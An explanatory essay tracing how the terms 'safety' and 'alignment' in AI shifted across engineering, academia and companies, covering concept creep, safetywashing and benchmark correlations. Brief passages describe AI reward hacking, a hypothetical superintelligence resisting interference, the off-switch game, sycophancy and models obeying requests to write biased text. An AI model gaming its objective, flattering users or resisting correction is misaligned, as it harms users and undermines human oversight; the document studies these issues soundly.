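# How industry vocabulary has shaped what counts as AI safety

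## How words can steer attention to some risks and away from others

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People in the field disagree about which harms that covers. Some prioritize harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to mental health. Others worry mainly about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-assisted weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. This disagreement affects the field's whole vocabulary: safety, alignment, trustworthy AI, red teaming, frontier AI, responsible scaling, guardrails and, lately, security.

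AI companies use all of these terms, and critics accuse them of doing so to draw attention to the dangers that suit them. But several of the terms came from academics, nonprofits, the military or safety engineering (the older discipline of keeping the risk of harm from aircraft, power plants and similar systems acceptably low), and companies adopted them later. We would need to trace the history of each term to determine whether, and how much, industry changed what counts as AI safety.

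### The systems and the people who name them

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and it writes by repeating that step. It runs on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths called weights. Developers train the model by running a vast quantity of text through it, rather than by writing rules for how it should answer. The training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

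After this first stage, a model can continue almost any text in the style of its sources, whether the text is a recipe or a racist joke. Companies then adjust the model to make a product they can sell. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then change the language model's weights so that its answers score higher with the second model. The raters usually follow written instructions, so the people who write those instructions influence what the chatbot will and won't do.

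A single round of RLHF may make a chatbot more polite, less likely to insult minorities and less willing to explain how to culture a pathogen. The company that trained it can describe this as work on product quality, safety or alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend or value). Each description will lead outsiders to a different conclusion about which problem the company has solved.

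No single body controls the vocabulary. Companies name their products, tests and internal policies. Academics and nonprofit research groups name problems and fields, governments write terms into laws and agency titles, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish definitions. These groups sometimes use the same term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, including disruption to jobs. The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Two officials could therefore agree to prioritize systemic risk but have different dangers in mind.

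### Two research communities

The two outlooks on harm belong to two research communities, usually called AI ethics and AI safety. (Here "AI safety" has its narrow sense, though the phrase can also cover both.) Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether humans could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Researchers later turned that worry into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where effort does the most good, made preventing human extinction a moral priority and strongly influenced the field. The ethics community draws on social science and applied ethics, and studies fairness, accountability and transparency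 in systems already in use.

Suppose a hiring program marks women down. A safety researcher, who sees "alignment" as a problem of control, would tend to look for a fault in the objective the developers gave it. An ethics researcher, who wants to know whose values the system is supposed to match, would tend to ask about the company's past hiring, which supplied the data, and about who had the power to object.

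Ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised communities. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It depends on attention being scarce, so that more for one danger means less for another. That is plausible for a grant committee or a minister's schedule, but less obvious for a field whose total funding can grow. Engineers, in turn, complain that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" is hard to turn into a change in a model's design. But a regulator or a court can act on a finding of injustice without changing the model's code.

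Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They sorted these using a list of 114 safety keywords and a list of 102 ethics keywords, and only 609 papers matched both. Among co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

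Because the method relies on vocabulary, researchers who study the same problem under different names will look further apart than they are. For example, ethics researchers write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", but both want to know what happens inside an opaque model. People also matched both lists more often than single papers did. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched both somewhere in their work.

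### Four ways a word can shift attention

The philosopher Kitsik argues in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (2025) that quarrels over words such as "racism" and "sexual harassment" are really about how a community divides its limited attention, meaning its funding, time, space and effort. This helps to explain why labels matter to both camps. Using a word more widely moves attention in two ways. First, a strong word alarms people, who then act or pass the story on. Second, it can bring new cases under existing commitments. A university that has publicly promised to deal with sexual harassment has to respond once people accept the term for a new kind of conduct on campus, even if the term doesn't alarm the rector.

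Commitment is probably the more useful idea for AI, where companies and governments have made many public promises about safety. By Kitsik's reasoning, if people come to accept that a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager is a safety matter, a company with a safety team has to find someone to deal with it.

Naming a field can steer attention because funders and experts use the name to judge who belongs in it. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of the metaphors in AI policy, argues that terminology affects which disciplines work on a problem, what tools they bring and which risks they raise. In *AI Security Priorities*, for instance, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out an agenda for a field of "AI security" and ask for harmonised terminology and more investment. They disclose that their recommendations could expand the market for two firms where some of them work. The disclosure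 does not prove that commercial interest shaped how they defined the field, and RAND, a research institute that employs several of them, sent the paper to independent reviewers and told the reviewers about the conflict of interest.

Harm-related words can gradually spread to cases they did not cover before, which the psychologist Nick Haslam named concept creep. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, illustrate its two directions with bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The concept spread horizontally, to different kinds of cases, when people began to speak of bullying at work or on social media, and vertically, to milder cases, when a single incident became enough to count as bullying.

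Such widening can draw attention to people whose suffering others used to ignore. It can also make the concept seem trivial, or lead people to respond too strongly to mild cases. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened in both directions.

Some terms are useful because they are loosely defined. *AI is Like…* gives the example of "ethical AI", a phrase so broad that parties with different principles can back a shared programme under it. Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorised agreement. A company that wants voluntary guidelines and a campaign group that wants a ban on face recognition could both sign a declaration in favour of ethical AI. If they had to agree on definitions first, they might never form a coalition. But someone later has to apply the text, and whoever has the most lawyers and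 engineers may well decide what it means.

A word like "ethics" can also improve the reputation of whoever uses it. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, apply the term "ethics washing" to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". An example would be a company that publishes ethical principles but decides what to release solely by its product schedule. A critique in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) extends the charge to the way companies influence the wider debate about ethics, by funding research that favours their agendas and choosing which outside thinkers to engage with.

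Safetywashing is the same practice using the language of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can make it possible. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it studied correlated closely with a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and report its higher score as progress on safety. Truthfulness scores were among those that rose with capability, while bias scores did so much less.

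Safetywashing is hard to prove against a particular company. Anyone with the data can check for greenwashing by comparing a factory's emissions with its advertising, but experts still disagree about which work makes AI safer. A team that concentrates on bias because it finds the arguments about extinction weak is doing safety work by its own standards. Its opponents may call the same work safetywashing.

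### Three questions for each term, and the limits of wording as evidence

A history of any of these terms has to establish who used it first, how its meaning changed and what drove the change (such as a new law, a scandal, an election or a rival's product), and which risks were added or dropped along the way. Knowing who used a term first keeps critics from blaming companies for words they borrowed, but it can't show that the companies are blameless, because a borrower may change a word more than its inventor did. The question about risks is the hardest to answer, because documents record wording far better than they record attention.

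A recent executive order changed the US government's term for AI without changing which systems the term covered. In September 2026 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Researchers and companies typically use the new term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gave it the existing legal definition of AI. California told its own agencies to keep the old term, and the federal Departments of State and Energy continued to use both.

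Vivid language does not always have the effect its users want. According to *AI is Like…*, campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach was less successful against "killer robots". The review also describes a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most participants in both groups preferred law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to policies in the style of public health.

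Kitsik doubts that a broad word blurs people's thinking much. Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes and do not confuse them. Likewise, an aircraft engineer and a campaigner against biased hiring software can both use the word "safety" and know that they are dealing with different problems. Kitsik thinks experiments are needed to tell whether a word loses force as its meaning broadens. There is some evidence that people who see marginal examples of a harm come to judge it less serious, but an institution may keep its public commitments anyway.

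Whether a term's meaning has widened also needs checking. Xiao and colleagues expected to find that "anxiety" and "depression" had come to include milder cases between 1970 and 2018. They searched more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and more than 500 million words of general American text, and scored the emotional severity of the words within five places of each term. Severity instead rose for both terms in both collections, possibly because writers had come to treat the two conditions more clinically.

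If a new word did move attention in AI, there should be signs of it in budgets, job descriptions, developers' pre-release tests and legal duties. The order of events also matters, because an institution may decide to drop a risk before it renames itself.

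## What "safety" meant in engineering and what it came to cover in AI

Engineers call equipment "safe" when its risks are acceptable, even if it can still cause harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines *safety* in its online dictionary, Electropedia, as "freedom from unacceptable risk" to the world outside the equipment. A chainsaw can be safe in this sense if the remaining risk is acceptable for trained people doing a particular job.

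The commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems on which people's safety depends, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, the standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, including harm that results from damage to property or the environment. It defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values, in the wording Johnson reproduces in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. Engineers can't determine how many valve failures a town should tolerate just by calculating how often the valve will fail.

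Engineers assess a risk by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In one common scheme, frequent minor injuries and a remote chance of several deaths fall into the same class. An operator may tolerate a risk of that class only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Developers in many dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Fearnley and Habli trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago.

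Some AI researchers still use "safety" in the engineering sense. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its definition from ISO 12100, a standard for machinery. A hazard, such as a hot surface, creates a hazardous situation when a person comes within its reach, and harm may follow. The paper's own list of hazards includes psychological ones.

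A chatbot fits the scheme badly. The same model may check a nurse's arithmetic and talk to a lonely teenager, and the acceptable risk probably differs between the two. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting on open AI systems, calls for a defined use case and for risk thresholds suited to each sector. Chatbots also present a technical obstacle because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people have programmed explicitly, whereas a neural network gets its behavior from training.

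### Accidents, extinction and offensive output

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set much of the field's early technical agenda. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, so AI developers helped define the field early on. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. It notes that public discussion often used "AI safety" for work to reduce the risk of such accidents.

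"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for finishing the job, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect). If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision (reward hacking). Or the designers may know what they want but be unable to check often enough that the robot is doing it, since it can't ask the staff about every stray object before throwing it out. Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring into an office the harsh chemicals it learned to use in a factory.

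An engineer would recognize the search for hazards, but the scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong and sets no level of acceptable risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the categories with real cases to find what the scheme overlooked. For instance, classifying design faults helps little when a manager buys an unsuitable system and ignores complaints about it.

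Amodei and colleagues left out extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these were unnecessary to the argument and likely to encourage imprecise speculation. They also left out privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse, but said they strongly supported work on these problems and listed them under "Related Problems in Safety". The paper can therefore be used to support either a broad or a narrow definition of the field.

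The extinction-risk sense is older and came from outside industry. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. The institute later turned to the dangers of such AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider public. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into a factory and stops anyone who tries to interfere. Burden calls this work "AI existential safety", which distinguishes it from safety in general.

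The paperclip machine and the cleaning robot both pursue the objective they were given and ignore what their designers wanted. This shared fault probably made the two senses of "safety" easy to merge. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks. It includes the five problems from 2016 in that field. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the same categories to analyze how AI might cause a catastrophe by accident. Amodei and colleagues had separated their list from extreme scenarios, but it became part of the case for taking those scenarios seriously.

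Companies had more influence on a third sense, in which safety means keeping a product from generating offensive or harmful material. Online platforms already had "trust and safety" teams to deal with harassment, fraud and other abuse by users. Once chatbots and image generators became mass products, deciding what they could produce came to resemble moderating users' posts. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that people now treated the choice of which ethnicities an image generator depicts as part of AI safety. Google had recently moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into Trust and Safety.

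In 2016, Amodei and colleagues mentioned offensive text as an example of what a model might produce when it confidently misjudges unfamiliar input. A trust-and-safety team, by contrast, treats the text itself as the problem, even if the model did exactly what a user asked.

### A wider word and a narrow field

Fearnley and Habli compare all this with the engineering definition and conclude that "safety" has crept beyond it to include systemic injustice and extinction risk. They also conclude that its psychological scope has widened from severe injury to moods and emotional wellbeing. As evidence, they cite the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted a definition that included poor labor practices in the AI supply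 chain. Other researchers proposed adding a mental health benchmark to the safety tests for language models.

Fearnley and Habli attribute the change in what "safety" covers mainly to the technology. A chatbot, unlike a railway signal, can hold intimate conversations with a vast number of people, so it can cause harms that engineers never had to consider. Fearnley and Habli do not blame companies in particular, though they call the scope of the word political.

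Fearnley and Habli's comparison is more convincing than the chronology it suggests. In Burden's history, concern about extinction was present from the beginning, so it can hardly be a late addition to *AI* safety. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are comparing two contexts as well as two periods. According to the IEC's dictionary, "safety" also changes its meaning in combination with other words, gradually in "product safety" and completely in "safety belt", so "AI safety" may have been a separate term from the start.

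Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider concept. It encourages people who manage risk to look at how different harms interact. It should also improve safety cases, because developers have to specify which harms they have reduced, and for whom. The drawbacks are quarrels between factions, an overloaded discipline and a vague word. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Some researchers also dislike the association with effective altruism that comes with extinction risk. Fearnley and Habli leave open whether the change is progress. Much may depend on who reads the document, because a regulator can send back a vague safety case, while press releases get no such review.

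A harm can also fall within the definition and go unnoticed. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique, describes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with gender. The applicant is harmed, but nothing has visibly gone wrong. Unless someone requires transparency, the system may still be considered safe.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the term "Safety Conception" for the view that AI safety includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They believe many researchers would agree with this view, but argue that in practice researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as somebody else's subject. On their account, the concept researchers think they are applying (the "manifest" concept) differs from the one that guides what they do (the "operative" concept).

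They identify two narrower concepts of AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to research that uses the methods of safety engineering. Their evidence is largely definitions and mission statements, such as the AI Alignment Forum's statement that it exists because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has faced. Such statements are only indirect evidence of what researchers do. The gap that Roytburg and Miller found between the co-author networks of safety and ethics researchers is better evidence for the claim.

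Both papers quote the same 2024 study, which found that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes. Fearnley and Habli use it to show that the concept of safety has widened, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini use it to show that the field is narrow. Both can be right, because including extinction widens a concept that used to cover burns, crashes and pollution, but a field that concentrates on extinction leaves out most of the harms from AI that it could deal with. Fearnley and Habli also rely more on governments, policy institutes and the designers of safety tests, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini look mainly at researchers, who could keep their old priorities even as official usage broadened.

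Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the operative concept to become as broad as the manifest one. One reason is that the broad concept explains what existing research has in common. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both, and research on resisting malicious prompts applies to either. The Engineering Conception, by contrast, would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license large training runs.

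They also argue that the broad concept would reduce more harm. They imagine three research communities: one ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and a third accepts only engineering. The unrestricted community does best because it never rejects a useful project for being the wrong kind. But this result nearly follows from how the communities are described. Actual funders rank projects imperfectly, and a company that can choose among all harms may prefer the ones that are cheap to fix or embarrassing in the press, so a restriction can protect work that would otherwise be neglected.

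Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a version of this worry. They say that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it had more merit. Judging merit requires weighing a small chance of disaster against, say, a million unfair loan refusals, and they offer no common scale for doing so.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception of AI safety encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model. Under this conception, only the team that connects its result to future systems has done safety research, and the people most likely to make that connection are already concerned about those systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want shared conferences, and they don't want AI labs to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This is a good argument against using the word "safety" as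 a test of belief, but it doesn't show that every harm needs the same specialists.

### The quarrel of 2024

The dispute reached the press in March 2024, after Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as Black and a panel of the White House's AI advisory committee had discussed what AI safety should include. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans were different problems and needed different names. He said most people working on AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk. He guessed they were trying to broaden any word for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

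Albergotti's article contains no evidence for this charge about motive beyond the hostility Yudkowsky described. People who worked on bias had a simpler reason to want the word "safety", since governments and companies were funding "AI safety". Still, Yudkowsky's fear could come true even if nobody intended it. A minister with a fixed safety budget could spend it all on fairness audits and truthfully report that the government was funding AI safety.

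Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said that academics and then trust-and-safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical issues in future advanced systems. In Albergotti's own account, a small group had used "AI safety" for catastrophic risk for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields. The paper from 2021 fits that account, but the list of related problems from 2016 gives Nelson some support. Her claim seems better supported for "safety" at technology companies than for the phrase "AI safety".

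Albergotti's own objection was practical. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. One person at the panel also worried that combining content moderation with the prevention of bioweapons would make the whole subject look partisan. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on extinction risk, suggested naming each concern, such as deepfakes. That would be clearer, but by Kitsik's reasoning, existing promises about safety may no longer cover a harm once it isn't called a safety issue.

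### What safety tests measure

Developers have to turn "safety" into a score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared such scores with general capability. They used principal component analysis on 26 chat models' results from twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Then they checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score did. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse, and zero means no relationship.

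| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
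| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models had more knowledge of ethics, but they also flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The choice of formula also affected the results. One common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test, while another had a 20.1% correlation.

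Ren and colleagues proposed limiting AI safety, within machine learning research, to goals that can be separated from general capability. That would help a funder who doesn't want to pay for improvements that bigger models will bring anyway. It is also another narrow definition, and a safety engineer would find it odd, because a car that gets better at seeing pedestrians is safer, whatever made its vision improve. Ren and colleagues blamed safetywashing partly on companies' public relations, but also on researchers who described capability work as safety to win grants, and on people's tendency to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research.

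The models in that study are now old, but later audits have found related problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks, but worst at recognizing harmless records as harmless.

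Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, went back to the engineering idea of risk. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 81% tested only for known, predefined dangers, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the request in real use, which estimates how often failures happen but not how much harm each one does. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also more common, so on their data the model would fail on about one query in 15,000 for hate and one in 90,000 for self-harm.

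A single safety score can hide the range of things "safety" covers in AI. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. They caution that this may be because the concepts are many-sided, rather than because the tests are bad.

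They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

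## How the meaning of "alignment" moved from future machines to today's products

Developers often describe the training behind such scores as "alignment". An academic and a nonprofit brought the word into use in 2014, mainly to describe a problem with machines that nobody had yet built. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to describe turning a language model into a helpful assistant.

### Where the word came from

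In his essay *Of myths and moonshine* (November 14, 2014), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the danger of AI as a mismatch between a machine's objective and what people value. If the objective covers only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For instance, a robot taxi rewarded only for short journeys might corner so hard that its passengers are sick. Russell wanted AI that was "provably aligned with human values". He also thought engineers would have to solve this "value alignment problem" for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people, so even in 2014 "alignment" wasn't only about future machines.

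Russell and his collaborators later expressed the problem mathematically. In January 2020 Quanta Magazine described one of their models, the off-switch game, in which a robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, or +10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. It can also ask Harriet first and let her switch it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will approve 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves will be worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. Russell's group proved that a robot built this way will leave the decision to the human unless it is completely certain what she would choose.

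The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tied "alignment" to superintelligence. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This research agenda, which MIRI announced on December 23, 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, set out three challenges: making the system pursue its goals reliably, specifying good goals, and making the system cooperate when its programmers correct it, since the first version will contain mistakes.

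Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that explained why a system would behave well, and they wanted it before anyone had to rely on the system. They did not think good test results would be enough. They cited an experiment in which an algorithm, told to make an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board would not have shown this, because nobody would have thought to include the computers.

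We have only participants' recollections of how the word reached MIRI. A staff member later recalled that Russell had suggested it in 2014, and that MIRI dropped "value" from the name so that people wouldn't mistake learning human values for the whole problem. The staff member said MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI", the institute's older name for its goal, on October 23 and had switched to "aligned AI" by November 20. Russell's essay appeared between those dates, which fits this account. But the staff member also remembered earlier drafts with the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". Someone who later asked Russell reported that he denied coining the name. Two researchers had also published a paper on "value alignment" as early as 2002.

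Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, preferred the name "AI control" and was using it for his blog in February 2016 (*Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, 2016). *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016), which he published that November, treats the three as increasingly specific problems, with safety the broadest. Christiano recalls that he switched to "AI alignment" in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it in an email discussion. Some people had disliked "control" because it sounded adversarial.

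In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant aligned in this sense can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. Wei Dai, another researcher, objected that the definition left out problems such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI, and so implied that those problems mattered less. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to set research priorities, though he still wanted a separate name for the problem he was working on.

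The term spread quickly after that. The researcher Rohin Shah started an alignment newsletter in April 2018, the AI Alignment Forum opened in July, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, whose lead author, Jan Leike, then worked at DeepMind, addressed how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". MIRI had written about the interests of humanity, whereas this paper referred to the intentions of a user, a word that implies a product.

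### How laboratories tied the word to a method

In December 2021, a team at Anthropic defined alignment in a way that a company could train for. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory answers and politely refuses to help build a bomb. The team chose these criteria because they were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI.

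The simplest method Askell and colleagues tested was to put a long prompt before the user's question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. The researchers expected this method to have serious limits, because a model could learn to imitate an honest-sounding assistant without being honest about its own abilities.

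Askell and colleagues' definition made avoiding discrimination and offensive language part of alignment, but it also made human correction less prominent. They considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intend, but included it only in an appendix. This criterion is close to what Soares and Fallenstein wanted from a system whose programmers need to fix it.

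Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes its definition of alignment as pragmatic. It raises the concern that its techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful biases that could still appear in subtler situations.

OpenAI was using "alignment" to describe a commercial model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) addressed a practical fault in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next fragment of a web page, but customers wanted it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues called that difference misalignment. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce a new model, InstructGPT.

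In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than 1% as many adjustable weights as GPT-3. The additional training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues treated alignment as a way to improve a product, concluding that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on it was a better investment than building a larger model.

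InstructGPT also reduced some harms. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was not significantly less biased.

Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how customers would use the text. The contractors instead recorded more specific faults, such as harmful advice, sexual or violent content, insults to a protected group, or an answer inappropriate for a customer assistant.

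During training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user even when a request was potentially harmful, but it asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The resulting models usually followed instructions. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation. Better alignment in this sense can make a model more dangerous when its user is malicious.

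In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on what it called superalignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems "much smarter than humans follow human intent" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's work, and OpenAI expected that to fail once a system was far more intelligent than its judges. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. It kept this work separate from its safety work on ChatGPT, which covered bias, misuse and disinformation.

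The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share. One of them said OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

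OpenAI gave a different explanation. It said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, replied to Leike that safety needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a move away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing the ones in development. His sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Still, a company's failure to provide the computing power it promised is better evidence of its priorities than what it wrote about alignment.

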